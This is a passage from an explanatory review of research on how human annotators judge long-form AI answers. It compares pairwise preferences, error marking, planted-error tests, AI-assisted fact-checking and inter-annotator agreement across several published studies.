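|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6/8 | 3/3 |
| Answer B | 5/5 | 2/3 |

The table shows what was wrong with each answer, but the winner still depends on the rule for counting B's omission. If the two shares count equally, A wins by 1.75 to 1.67. If the annotator marks the missing point against one of B's five claims, B wins by 1.8 to 1.75, as before. If a whole-answer label counts against all five claims, B scores zero for completeness and loses by 1.75 to 1.

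Someone also has to write the list. This is easy when the question limits what belongs on it, as the mountain question does. But for the question about wages, two experts could write good lists with little in common, and an answer that did well on one might do badly on the other.

### What the detail costs

Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography because annotators had to check between 26 and 41 claims in a text of 110 to 155 words on average. Song and colleagues found that translators who only chose the better of two translations needed about 60% less time per translation than those who marked errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors in two translations side by side took about 20% more time per translation than marking them one at a time.

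Workers in the study by Wu and colleagues spent about six minutes per question, whether they were marking and correcting one answer or comparing all six pairs of four answers. A team that only needs to pick a winner therefore gets much more from comparisons for the same money.

The difference may be smaller when experts have to justify their choice. The experts hired by Sachdeva and colleagues took 15 to 20 minutes to mark errors in two answers and explain their preference, no longer than Xu and colleagues' experts took to explain a preference alone. The two studies used different questions, but an expert who reads closely enough to explain a choice has probably already found many of the errors.

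### HaluQuestQA

Sachdeva and colleagues formally published the experts' dataset, HaluQuestQA, in July 2025. They call it the first work to locate errors in long-form answers, although Wu and colleagues had marked error spans in such answers in 2023.

HaluQuestQA covers 698 ELI5 questions in physics, chemistry, biology, technology, economics, history and law. Sachdeva and colleagues used questions posted between November 2022 and March 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have seen the Reddit answers. For each question, they took the highest-voted Reddit answer and had GPT-4 write one of about the same length, which averaged 100 words. They chose three experts for each field after a trial with ten questions. The experts saw the two answers in random order and marked about 1,800 spans across the five error types.

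The experts preferred GPT-4's answer in 80.7% of cases, ranging from 67% in physics to 91% in history, though they often disagreed about which answer was better. A leaderboard would show only a clear win for GPT-4.

The marks also show that both kinds of answer often left out important information and gave unhelpful references. GPT-4 supplied wrong or invented web links, while the Reddit answers wandered off topic. About 40% of the technology and economics questions were also marked as containing a false assumption, which someone comparing two answers could easily miss if neither answer corrected it.

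Both sides scored high on factuality, so the study is good evidence that a preference can hide omissions and bad references, but weaker evidence that it hides false sentences. The answers could look more accurate than they were because experts had no answer key and may have missed errors, and because they sometimes used the error types loosely. In an answer about diet sodas, for example, an expert marked a sentence as incomplete but said that artificial ingredients do not necessarily contribute to poor health, which is an objection to the facts.

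The experts' reasons for their preferences also lend some support to pairwise comparison. They often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding, none of which was among the five error types.

Sachdeva and colleagues report that GPT-4 also had the better overall score in every field, but the score doesn't independently confirm the preference, because preference is one of its five parts. If the parts count equally, the 80.7% preference by itself gives GPT-4 a lead of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

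The experts' instructions were to mark the errors first and then weigh the good and bad points of each answer. Many chose GPT-4's answer just after marking a missing point or an invented link in it, so their preferences do not show that they overlooked its faults.

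## Whether overall preferences register factual errors

A false claim may not affect an annotator's preference, either because the annotator doesn't notice the error or because they notice it and still think the answer is better. Of the two annotators who preferred Answer A, one may have believed the sentence about ovens, while the other may have known it was false but thought it unimportant for boiling food. Their votes would be identical even though only the first annotator was mistaken about the facts.

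Annotators who miss errors may do better with sources to check, more time or training in the subject. These would not change the mind of someone who saw an error and thought it minor. Researchers who want such errors to count for more have to tell annotators what to put first, as Nakano and colleagues did when they placed unsupported information at the top of their list.

Annotators may also let a feature that isn't a merit outweigh an error. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes a language-model judge's failure to detect a factual mistake from its preference for features irrelevant to the task. An annotator who picks A because it looks thorough may have both missed that the oven sentence is false and favoured an irrelevant feature, while one who knows the sentence is false and picks A for its useful advice has done neither.

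### The reasons annotators give

The simplest way to find out whether errors affect preferences is to ask annotators why they chose as they did. Xu and colleagues collected 260 judgements, each with a written justification, from 13 experts on 140 pairs of answers. Each pair contained a popular Reddit answer and either an answer by GPT-3 (75 pairs) or a less popular Reddit answer (65 pairs).

Averaged over the seven fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the Reddit answers were much longer than in the other fields. These figures alone don't show whether the experts cared about accuracy. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choice on 68% of the pairs, but longer answers often cover more of the question, so this doesn't show that the experts preferred length itself.

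The justifications are more informative. The team drew 50 justifications at random from the experts' comparisons of human and GPT-3 answers, and another 50 from WebGPT's contractors' comparisons of human and WebGPT answers. They noted which of nine qualities each justification mentioned and whether each one had decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factuality 36 times, more than any other quality, and the contractors mentioned it 20 times. Experts named completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6 for the contractors, who put more weight on conciseness and specific detail. But ease of understanding decided the choice most often in both groups.

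Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of factuality. This is plausible, since the contractors mostly checked whether a quoted source backed a statement, which covered only part of each answer. But the comparison is weak evidence for it. The two groups judged different systems' answers to different questions, and WebGPT's answers may have contained fewer errors to mention. The experts' justifications were also about three times as long, which left more room to mention everything. A gap of 12 to 6 between two samples of 50 could also easily be due to chance.

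An expert may also mention factuality without basing the choice on it, for example to say that both answers are accurate, and then choose for another reason. That would explain how factuality could come up so often while ease of understanding decided more choices. Experts may also have seen errors and forgiven them.

Two of the published justifications suggest that a factual error can count against an answer or in its favor. An expert who compared two answers about blood clots noticed that one wrongly described blood thinners as breaking up clots, and counted this against it. Another expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top. GPT-3's answer named a hormone and sun exposure, while the Reddit answer offered a single theory. The expert chose GPT-3's answer for covering both hormonal and environmental causes, but also wrote that 95% of cases are due to a form of hair loss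 that runs in families. If so, sun exposure can explain few cases, and part of what the expert counted as completeness may have been a factual error.

Xu and colleagues also trained a small language model on WebGPT's overall preferences and tested whether it could predict which of two answers people had judged more factual. It was right 63% of the time on each of three sets of comparisons, so overall preferences carry some information about perceived accuracy. Picking the longer answer was right 57%, 68% and 57% of the time, so the preferences may not carry much more information than length does.

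### What factual errors cost an answer

Another weakness of justifications is that people don't always know what swayed them. Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by collecting overall scores and error marks for the same texts, then calculating how much lower the scores are when an error is present.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared error annotations with overall scores for 900 texts. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. The tasks were to summarize a news article, describe a product or answer a how-to question. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as a factual error, repetition or a refusal to answer a reasonable request. A separate group scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The team fitted a Lasso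 regression, which gives each error type a weight and sets the weights of poor predictors to zero. A weight is the number of points by which the score is expected to fall when the error is present.

Six of the ten error types got a weight above zero. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. An answer is inconsistent when it misreports something in the request, such as the article it is meant to summarize. Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single score is likely to hide both factual errors and inconsistencies.

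The lower weight for factual errors than for refusals is weaker evidence that overall preferences miss such errors than it seems. A refusal gives the reader nothing, while an answer with a factual error may be useful in every other sentence. Workers also marked only whether an answer contained a factual error, so one wrong date counted the same as an answer that was false throughout. If a worker wrongly marked an accurate answer as false, the people scoring it had no reason to give it a lower score, which shrinks the weight. Refusals are easy to recognize, and the workers agreed about them more than about factual errors.

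Kamoda and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. For each question, three crowd workers rated two Reddit answers and two by ChatGPT. From these ratings, the team worked out how much each quality contributes to acceptability, their overall score from 0 to 3. With the weights rounded, their formula amounts to

acceptability = 3 − 2.05 × (3 − F)/3 − 0.74 × |I| − 0.34 × |S|

F is the factuality rating, from 0 (not accurate) to 3 (accurate). I is the amount of information, from −1 (too little) through 0 (enough) to 1 (too much). S is formality, from −1 (too casual) to 1 (too formal). The vertical bars mean that too much and too little are penalized equally. On held-out ratings, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real scores.

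Factuality has by far the largest weight, 2.05, but an answer loses that much only if its accuracy rating falls from 3 to 0. A drop from 3 to 2 lowers the score by 0.68, slightly less than the penalty for giving too little information. Suppose an annotator rates Answer A's accuracy as 2 and finds nothing else wrong with it, and gives Answer B full marks except for too little information. The formula gives A 2.32 and B 2.26, almost a tie. If the annotator rates A's accuracy as 1, A drops to 1.63 and B wins easily. So the result depends on whether the annotator notices A's two errors and how serious the annotator thinks they are.

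#### A misprint in the formula

The formula above corrects what is almost certainly a misprint in the paper. The printed step for putting the ratings on a common scale treats formality as if it ran from 0 to 3 and factuality as if 0 were the ideal. As printed, it would deduct about six points from a fully accurate answer for its accuracy, on a scale that only goes up to 3.

The weights are unaffected if the two names were swapped only in that line. But if they were also swapped in the reported weights, factuality would have the smallest weight, 0.34, and the main finding would be wrong. This can be checked because Kamoda and colleagues also trained a decision tree, which predicts acceptability through a series of tests on the other ratings, and reported how many ratings reached each branch. The averages below come from those counts.

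| Factuality rating | Number of ratings | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 253 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 463 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 798 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1,366 | 2.5 |

The finding holds despite the misprint. Acceptability rises by 2.3 points from the top row to the bottom. A weight of 0.34 could account for only a third of a point of that rise, while 2.05 accounts for most of it. The tree, which doesn't use the faulty step, also relies mainly on factuality, with an importance of 0.69 against 0.20 for amount of information and 0.11 for formality.

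In about 61% of the same cases, the annotator gave an answer the same number for factuality and acceptability, which is a reason for caution. People may care about accuracy that much, or they may form one impression of an answer and enter it twice.

### Why the two results differ

Differences between the studies explain part of the conflict. Kamoda and colleagues dropped questions that ChatGPT had declined to answer, so their data couldn't include refusals, the fault that lowered overall ratings most in Hosking and colleagues' study. They also used one rating for accuracy, whereas Hosking and colleagues split false content into two error types. The tasks also differed. Someone who asks why food cooks slowly on a mountain wants a true explanation, while someone reading a product description may care more about whether it is lively.

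The annotators also had very different opportunities to find errors. Kamoda and colleagues gave their 201 workers, selected from an initial 700, ten web pages per question from a Google search. The workers spent 13 to 14 minutes on the four answers. In the other study, the people marking errors were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but those giving overall scores were asked only how happy they would be with each text. The scorers earned £0.30 per pair of texts, a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical scorer spent less than a minute and a half on each pair, which leaves little time to look anything up.

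The web pages may explain the difference, but neither study tested this by giving pages to only some of its annotators. The pages didn't settle every question of fact, because Kamoda and colleagues' annotators agreed less about factuality than about any other rating. Each annotator's acceptability score followed that annotator's own view of the facts, so the large weight measures how much people mark down an answer they believe is inaccurate, whether or not it is.

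There is direct evidence on one more explanation, which is that the same people gave all the ratings. Hosking and colleagues also collected an overall score from the workers who had marked errors, after they had done so. For almost every type of error, these scores followed the marks more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. The order of the systems changed as well:

| Source of the texts | Marked as having a factual error | Score from people who only scored | Score from people who first marked errors |
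|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 4.2% | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 5.6% | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Human writers | 8.3% | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 5.0% | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 6.9% | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The human writers, whose texts had the most factual errors marked, fell from third place to last. The bottom three scores in the last column are within 0.02 of each other, so their exact order means little, but the human writers' drop of 0.12 points was one of the two largest. The other was by Falcon, which had the most texts marked for irrelevant material and for ignoring formatting instructions.

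Looking for errors first may have made these workers take errors more seriously. A poor impression of a text may also have made them readier to mark errors in it. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they included texts that answered a different request. Workers marked more factual errors in these texts, even though the texts were no more likely to be false. When one annotator gives every rating, one rating can affect another in the same way, so Kamoda and colleagues' weight of 2.05 is probably too high.

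Even so, annotators in their data almost never found an answer acceptable if they thought it entirely inaccurate, so people probably don't ignore the errors they notice. The low weight in the other study therefore more likely reflects errors that the scorers missed than errors they noticed but discounted. Ordinary pairwise preference is more like that study, because many annotators choose without first marking errors or having sources to hand.

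Both regressions predict scores for single texts, not choices between two. When Kamoda and colleagues also asked annotators to pick the best of the four answers, the annotators picked one of ChatGPT's 83% of the time. ChatGPT's answers averaged about 2.5 for factuality and the Reddit answers 1.8, so the choices were consistent with the factuality ratings. But ChatGPT's answers also came closer to the right amount of information and the right tone, so it is impossible to tell from the choices which of these qualities mattered.

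### What users choose

People who ask their own questions know what they want from an answer, but they often ask because they don't know the facts. Several studies have compared users' preferences with the results of fact-checking.

The most direct evidence on missed errors comes from programming. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% to be wordy. In a user study, participants still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time because the answers were comprehensive and well written. They overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

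The last figure measures how often participants failed to notice an error, which is the first of the two ways an error can fail to affect a preference. It is high for a field where people can often test an answer by running the code. Still, participants caught the misinformation in most cases, and they preferred ChatGPT's answers only about a third of the time. The two percentages don't show how many participants chose a wrong answer because they had missed the error. Some may have noticed it and still preferred the clearer explanation, perhaps because a wrong line of code is easy to fix once you understand the approach. The error rate is for ChatGPT in 2023 and doesn't show how often current models make errors.

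A small check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) suggests that many everyday conversations involve few factual claims. Most of the 50 conversations it covered were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, and only 12 responses made factual claims. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title by a real author. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it shows why plausible errors go unnoticed, since it took an expert to expose one.

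#### Citations that don't support the claim

Answers with references should be easier to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether voters prefer answers whose sources support them. They opened a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. They then added answer features to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS had done with length and formatting.

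Voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. To see whether the quality of the citations mattered, the team had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and label the page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. If two systems are otherwise equal, an advantage of one unit on a normalized scale (not one citation) in either number raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

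Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, probably because few of them opened the links, though the votes aren't enough to confirm this. The result is also only a correlation. Answers with many citations tend to contain more material, which voters may have liked. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false. Answer A's first sentence would still be true if it cited a page about mountain weather. The study is therefore better evidence that preferences don't reflect bad references than that they don't reflect false claims. Contradicting citations are closer to false claims, and voters did not clearly penalize them, but there may have been too few to detect an effect.

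Some preferences in these votes that looked like poor judgement of sources were reasonable. Voters were slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia, and more likely to choose those that cited technical sites, blogs and social media. Miroyan and colleagues read the rejected answers and found cases such as a question about sports news, where the preferred answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

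Researchers who vote on scientific answers behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers on the SciArena leaderboard and 169 comparisons from the ResearchQA dataset by 31 annotators with doctoral-level training. Both groups could open the cited sources. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over its rival grew by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference.

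| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

These researchers preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources, whereas the public had preferred more citations. They also penalized answers in which a numbered citation had no entry in the reference list or a listed reference was never cited. So when voters know the field, their preferences reflect at least some faults in the references. The ResearchQA figures come from a single pair of models and a small sample, and both sets of figures are correlations. In that sample, length mattered about twice as much as mismatched references.

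Hou and colleagues did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims. A reader can catch a mismatched reference without opening a source, but has to read the cited paper to discover that a real paper doesn't say what it is cited for. Hou and colleagues suggest giving annotators clear criteria for citations and tools that display the relevant passages, because even experts take shortcuts when they judge references.

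## Whether annotators find the errors that are there

Annotators who mark errors are told to look for what is wrong, while people choosing between answers usually aren't. Supporters of error annotation expect this instruction to help annotators find errors. Agreement between annotators can't test that expectation, since they may all miss the same error. Testing it requires texts with known errors, either found by more careful checking or planted by researchers.

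### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues ran such a test on 1,500 texts by five language models. The tasks were again news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The team varied the tone with hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. Two other instructions were to use simple language or complex language, and the remaining texts had no such instruction.

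Crowd workers then marked which types of error each text contained. Because an instruction about tone might change how many errors a model really makes, the authors also checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves. These are the shares of texts marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Requested tone | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
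| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked too few texts as containing errors for every tone, and the shortfall grew as the texts became more assertive. They marked more than half as many cautious texts as the authors did, but less than a tenth as many assertive ones. They also ranked the tones in the opposite order from the authors, so a developer with only the crowd's marks would have concluded that telling a model to sound sure of itself makes it more accurate. The authors found the fewest errors in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

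The authors' percentages are based on small counts (6 of 48 texts, 12 of 59 and 14 of 57), so the rise from the top row to the bottom could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

The crowd's percentages may understate what individual workers noticed. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four judgements of each text and kept the most common one, and they describe the second experiment's setup as similar. That rule drops any error that one worker finds and three miss. Voting makes sense for matters of taste, but an annotator who marks the oven sentence is right even if the other three don't mark it.

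The workers also had little time. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes reading both texts and checking each for seven types of error. They can't have looked up many facts in that time.

### Errors marked that are not there

Annotators can also mark errors that don't exist, as the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues shows. They paired some texts with the wrong request as attention checks. A guide to making gin might appear under a question about mending a bicycle, for example. The workers passed these checks, rating the mismatched text lower than the one beside it more than 97% of the time. Both texts in a pair came from the same model, so they should have been about equally accurate.

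The workers rightly marked the mismatched texts as irrelevant, and they didn't mark them more often for repetition, refusals or poor formatting. But they did mark them more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, although neither depends on the request and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of it. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced these marks. Or some workers may have read "incorrect" as "incorrect for this request", since a correct description of a kettle would be wrong as a description of the toaster the request asked about.

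Both experiments used a weaker form of error annotation than Sachdeva and colleagues did, because the workers didn't highlight anything. An annotator who has to highlight the false words would probably find it harder to mark an error that isn't there. Highlighting does less to prevent missed errors, because an annotator who believes a sentence has no reason to highlight it.

### What experts miss

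Better annotators with more time should miss fewer errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how many fewer, using reports by deep research systems. They hired PhD students who had each published in the field they would check. The students wrote the questions and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The team then selected about 40 sentences per report that were important or likely to be wrong, and the students judged them.

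About a quarter of these sentences were hidden tests. Of the 143 tests, 120 contained an error the team had planted, such as a citation to the wrong source, a reversed cause and effect, or a finding extended to fields it didn't apply to. The other 23 were true statements that their citations clearly supported. The students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

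The students judged 87 of the 143 test sentences correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The students caught between 64 and 87 of those errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the true sentences they judged correctly. Their wrong answers were mistakes rather than differences of opinion, since they accepted 99.3% of the intended answers when the team later showed them the test sentences and how it had made them.

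Research reports are harder to check than a hundred-word answer about baldness. Checking a single claim can take hours because the evidence is spread over several technical papers. But the study does show that subject knowledge and a financial incentive aren't enough to make annotators find the errors. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that even small mismatches of expertise mattered. A specialist in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and less accurate on a report about systems that look up documents, although both topics concern language models. Annotators also tired, concentrating on the first several claims and getting worse as the session went on.

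Adding a second annotator often raised agreement without making the labels more correct, because the second annotator tended to defer to the first unless they had exactly the same specialism.

Some errors take no specialist knowledge or web search to find, but readers notice them only if they remember what came earlier. Repetition is the clearest example. In the assertiveness experiment, the authors found it in 10.5% of the assertive texts, while the crowd workers found it in 1.2%. Splitting an answer into claims could make such errors harder to see, because annotators can correctly mark a repeated claim as true each time it appears.

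### Second looks at human labels

If annotators miss this much, existing collections of human fact labels should contain many mistakes. SAFE, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one with Google searches, provided an early sign of this. Its developers reported in 2024 that it sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators, as Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) note in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* That result reflects the annotators' errors as much as SAFE's accuracy. On the research reports that Huang and colleagues used, SAFE was right 55.9% of the time, less than the roughly 59% it would have scored by accepting every sentence.

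Huang and colleagues built a more thorough checker, which reads whole documents instead of search snippets, and ran it on existing datasets. They then had people recheck the human labels that differed from the checker's.

One of these datasets was ExpertQA, in which annotators had labelled sentences from language models' answers to questions written by experts. The team took 100 sentences labelled "definitely correct" and 100 labelled "definitely incorrect". The checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels. Fourteen of the disputed sentences made no checkable claim, such as a suggestion to narrow down the question. The team drew 30 of the other 76 at random and gave them to experts who saw neither the old label nor the checker's verdict. These experts agreed with the checker on 28 of them. One disputed sentence, labelled "correct", defined an in-memory database as one that doesn't keep data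 on disk, although many such databases do save to disk.

If the other disputed sentences followed the same pattern, about 71 of the 200 labels would be wrong. The error rate across the whole dataset is probably different, because the team chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences. The new experts could also use language models, which may make the same mistakes as the checker. ExpertQA doesn't record the evidence behind each label, so Huang and colleagues could not settle many of the disputes for certain.

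The paper could say more about SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims in which each label comes with sentences from a paper's abstract. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the quoted sentences didn't support the label. For example, the dataset labelled the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer as true, but the abstract reported no convincing link only for common variants of the gene. Experts looked at the other 17 without knowing which label came from the dataset and which from the checker. They could decide ten, and favoured the original label in six. The human labels in SciFact therefore had some value, and the quoted evidence made it possible to separate the good ones from the bad.

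### Help from AI

Huang and colleagues also tested whether AI could help the PhD students find what they had missed. An AI checker gave a verdict with reasons, and where its verdict differed from a student's label, the student decided whether to change the label. The team warned the students that both they and the checker made mistakes. The team ran three rounds, mostly with a better checker each time. The students' accuracy on the test sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the unaided first pass.

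In the first of these rounds, the checker alone was right on 104 of the 143 test sentences and the students alone on 87. Together they got 115 right:

| Student at first | AI checker | Student afterwards | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

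The students rejected the checker's bad advice 19 times out of 23, so they were not simply copying it. Some of the improvement may come from rereading the disputed sentences, since no group reread them without the checker's evidence. The bottom row shows that the method is limited when student and checker make the same mistake, because students were only sent back to sentences in dispute.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar in computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), they paid people to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. AI critics caught far more of the bugs than these contractors did. Contractors working with a critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors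 alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

The same team tried a critic on ChatGPT answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. In 24% of the cases where the critic flagged a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. For most of those answers, the reviewers didn't think the critic had found anything serious.

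Checkers have since become useful on published research, but they still miss many errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human reviewers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes that an AI checker claimed to find in papers on AI. The same checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Single AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have scored well.

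The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in AI systems that compare a doctor's notes with a transcript of the consultation. They gave each system an intact note and a copy with one fault. Depending on their design, the systems scored the faulty copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when a statement had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The systems did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which is the same remedy as a list of required points. Even then, the more sensitive of two such methods detected only 37% of the notes with omissions.

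Physicians don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. An annotator who relies on AI suggestions may therefore spend more time on Answer A's false sentences and less on Answer B's omissions.

Annotators also have to notice when the AI is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the changed ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings off by four points but only 29% of those off by two.

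### Preferences miss errors too

These results count against the claim that annotators will find errors when asked to look for them. They don't favour pairwise preference either, because people who choose between answers have the same weaknesses. In the assertiveness experiment, overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive people found the text. Some of that may be deserved, since a hesitant guide to making gin is less useful to the reader. But the assertive tone that led annotators to miss factual errors when marking them also went with higher scores from people who gave only an overall rating.

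Findeis and colleagues tested preferences directly with planted errors. They had a language model write two answers, each roughly five or eight sentences long, to each of 100 factual questions, and changed one to three names, dates or numbers in one of them. Three non-expert annotators compared every pair. They chose the answer without planted errors in 63% of comparisons, chose the other in 19%, and called 18% ties. Excluding ties, they were right 77% of the time.

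Some of the right choices must have been luck. If annotators who noticed nothing either called a tie or were equally likely to pick each answer, there were as many lucky choices as wrong ones, and the annotators noticed an error in about 44% of the comparisons. This estimate is rough, since someone might notice a wrong date and still prefer that answer for its style. It can't be compared with the 53% to 73% that the PhD students caught, because the texts and the annotators were too different. A fair comparison would need two similar groups working on the same answers with the same planted errors, one marking errors and the other choosing between answers.

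Error annotation still has an advantage over preference, because other people can check a mark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators highlighted the wrong part of each false claim and saved the passage that had convinced them. Two other people used the saved passages to judge 50 claims, and all three sets of labels matched for 94%. This shows that an outsider can follow the reasoning and challenge it, though it doesn't prove that the passages were reliable or complete.

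Such checks can also be quick when AI searches for the errors. In *One note in three* (2026), AI systems proposed 13,678 possible errors in medical notes, and filtering by importance and by two other AI models left 618. Two clinicians divided 33 of these between them, without seeing each other's cases, and upheld 32.

Rechecking the marks removes false alarms but doesn't recover missed errors, because nobody returns to a sentence that has no mark. Labelling every claim, as Min and colleagues did, partly solves this, since a reviewer can also check the claims labelled "supported". Planting errors in the answers helps estimate how many the annotators still miss. If they catch six out of ten planted errors and correctly mark 30 natural ones, the answers probably contain about 50 natural errors. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as natural ones. They were harder to spot in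 the code that McAleese and colleagues used, and if the same is true of long-form answers, the estimate of 50 is too high.

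## How far annotators agree under each method

Few studies plant errors to test whether annotators are right. Researchers more often report how far their annotators agree, though many do not. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted 14 studies in which experts judged answers to medical questions, and only four of them reported agreement.

One study comes closest to directly testing whether annotators agree more when they judge a long answer in pieces. It compares ratings of single sentences with ratings of whole answers. It doesn't test pairwise preference, because the annotators never chose between two answers.

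### Six physicians and 300 answers

Bologna and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app, such as "what causes ringworm?" Each question had three answers, one by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. The six annotators were physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience with patients. Three judged the answers to half of the questions, and the other three judged the rest.

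Each physician judged the same answers in two ways at different times. For whole-answer ratings, they used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the answer was medically correct, was relevant, and communicated risks. For sentence ratings, they saw the answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence on the same three qualities. The team drew six sentences at random from each answer, which covered most answers almost completely. To compare the two designs, the team merged the five points into three.

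The sentence ratings were scored in two ways. The first counts each sentence separately. The second combines the ratings into one verdict per answer. One incorrect sentence makes the answer incorrect, but one relevant sentence makes it relevant, and one sentence about risks means it communicates risks. Agreement is measured with Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

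| | Whole-answer ratings | Sentence ratings, scored in two ways |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

With sentence ratings, the physicians agreed more about correctness and much less about relevance. They agreed little about risks in either design. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check one sentence's correctness against medical knowledge, whereas relevance depends on several sentences and a missing warning doesn't appear in any sentence. In Answer A, for example, "It only makes the water boil away faster" is relevant only because the sentence before it is about turning up the flame. One physician called the sentence task "kind of tricky" for this reason.

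The result for correctness fits *LongEval* (2023), which found that annotators of long summaries agreed more about faithfulness to the source when they judged smaller units. Annotators can check both faithfulness and correctness one statement at a time. The relevance result suggests that judging smaller units doesn't improve agreement on every quality.

The two designs also gave different average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

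| | Correctness, whole / sentences | Relevance, whole / sentences | Risks, whole / sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| Physicians | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.29 |

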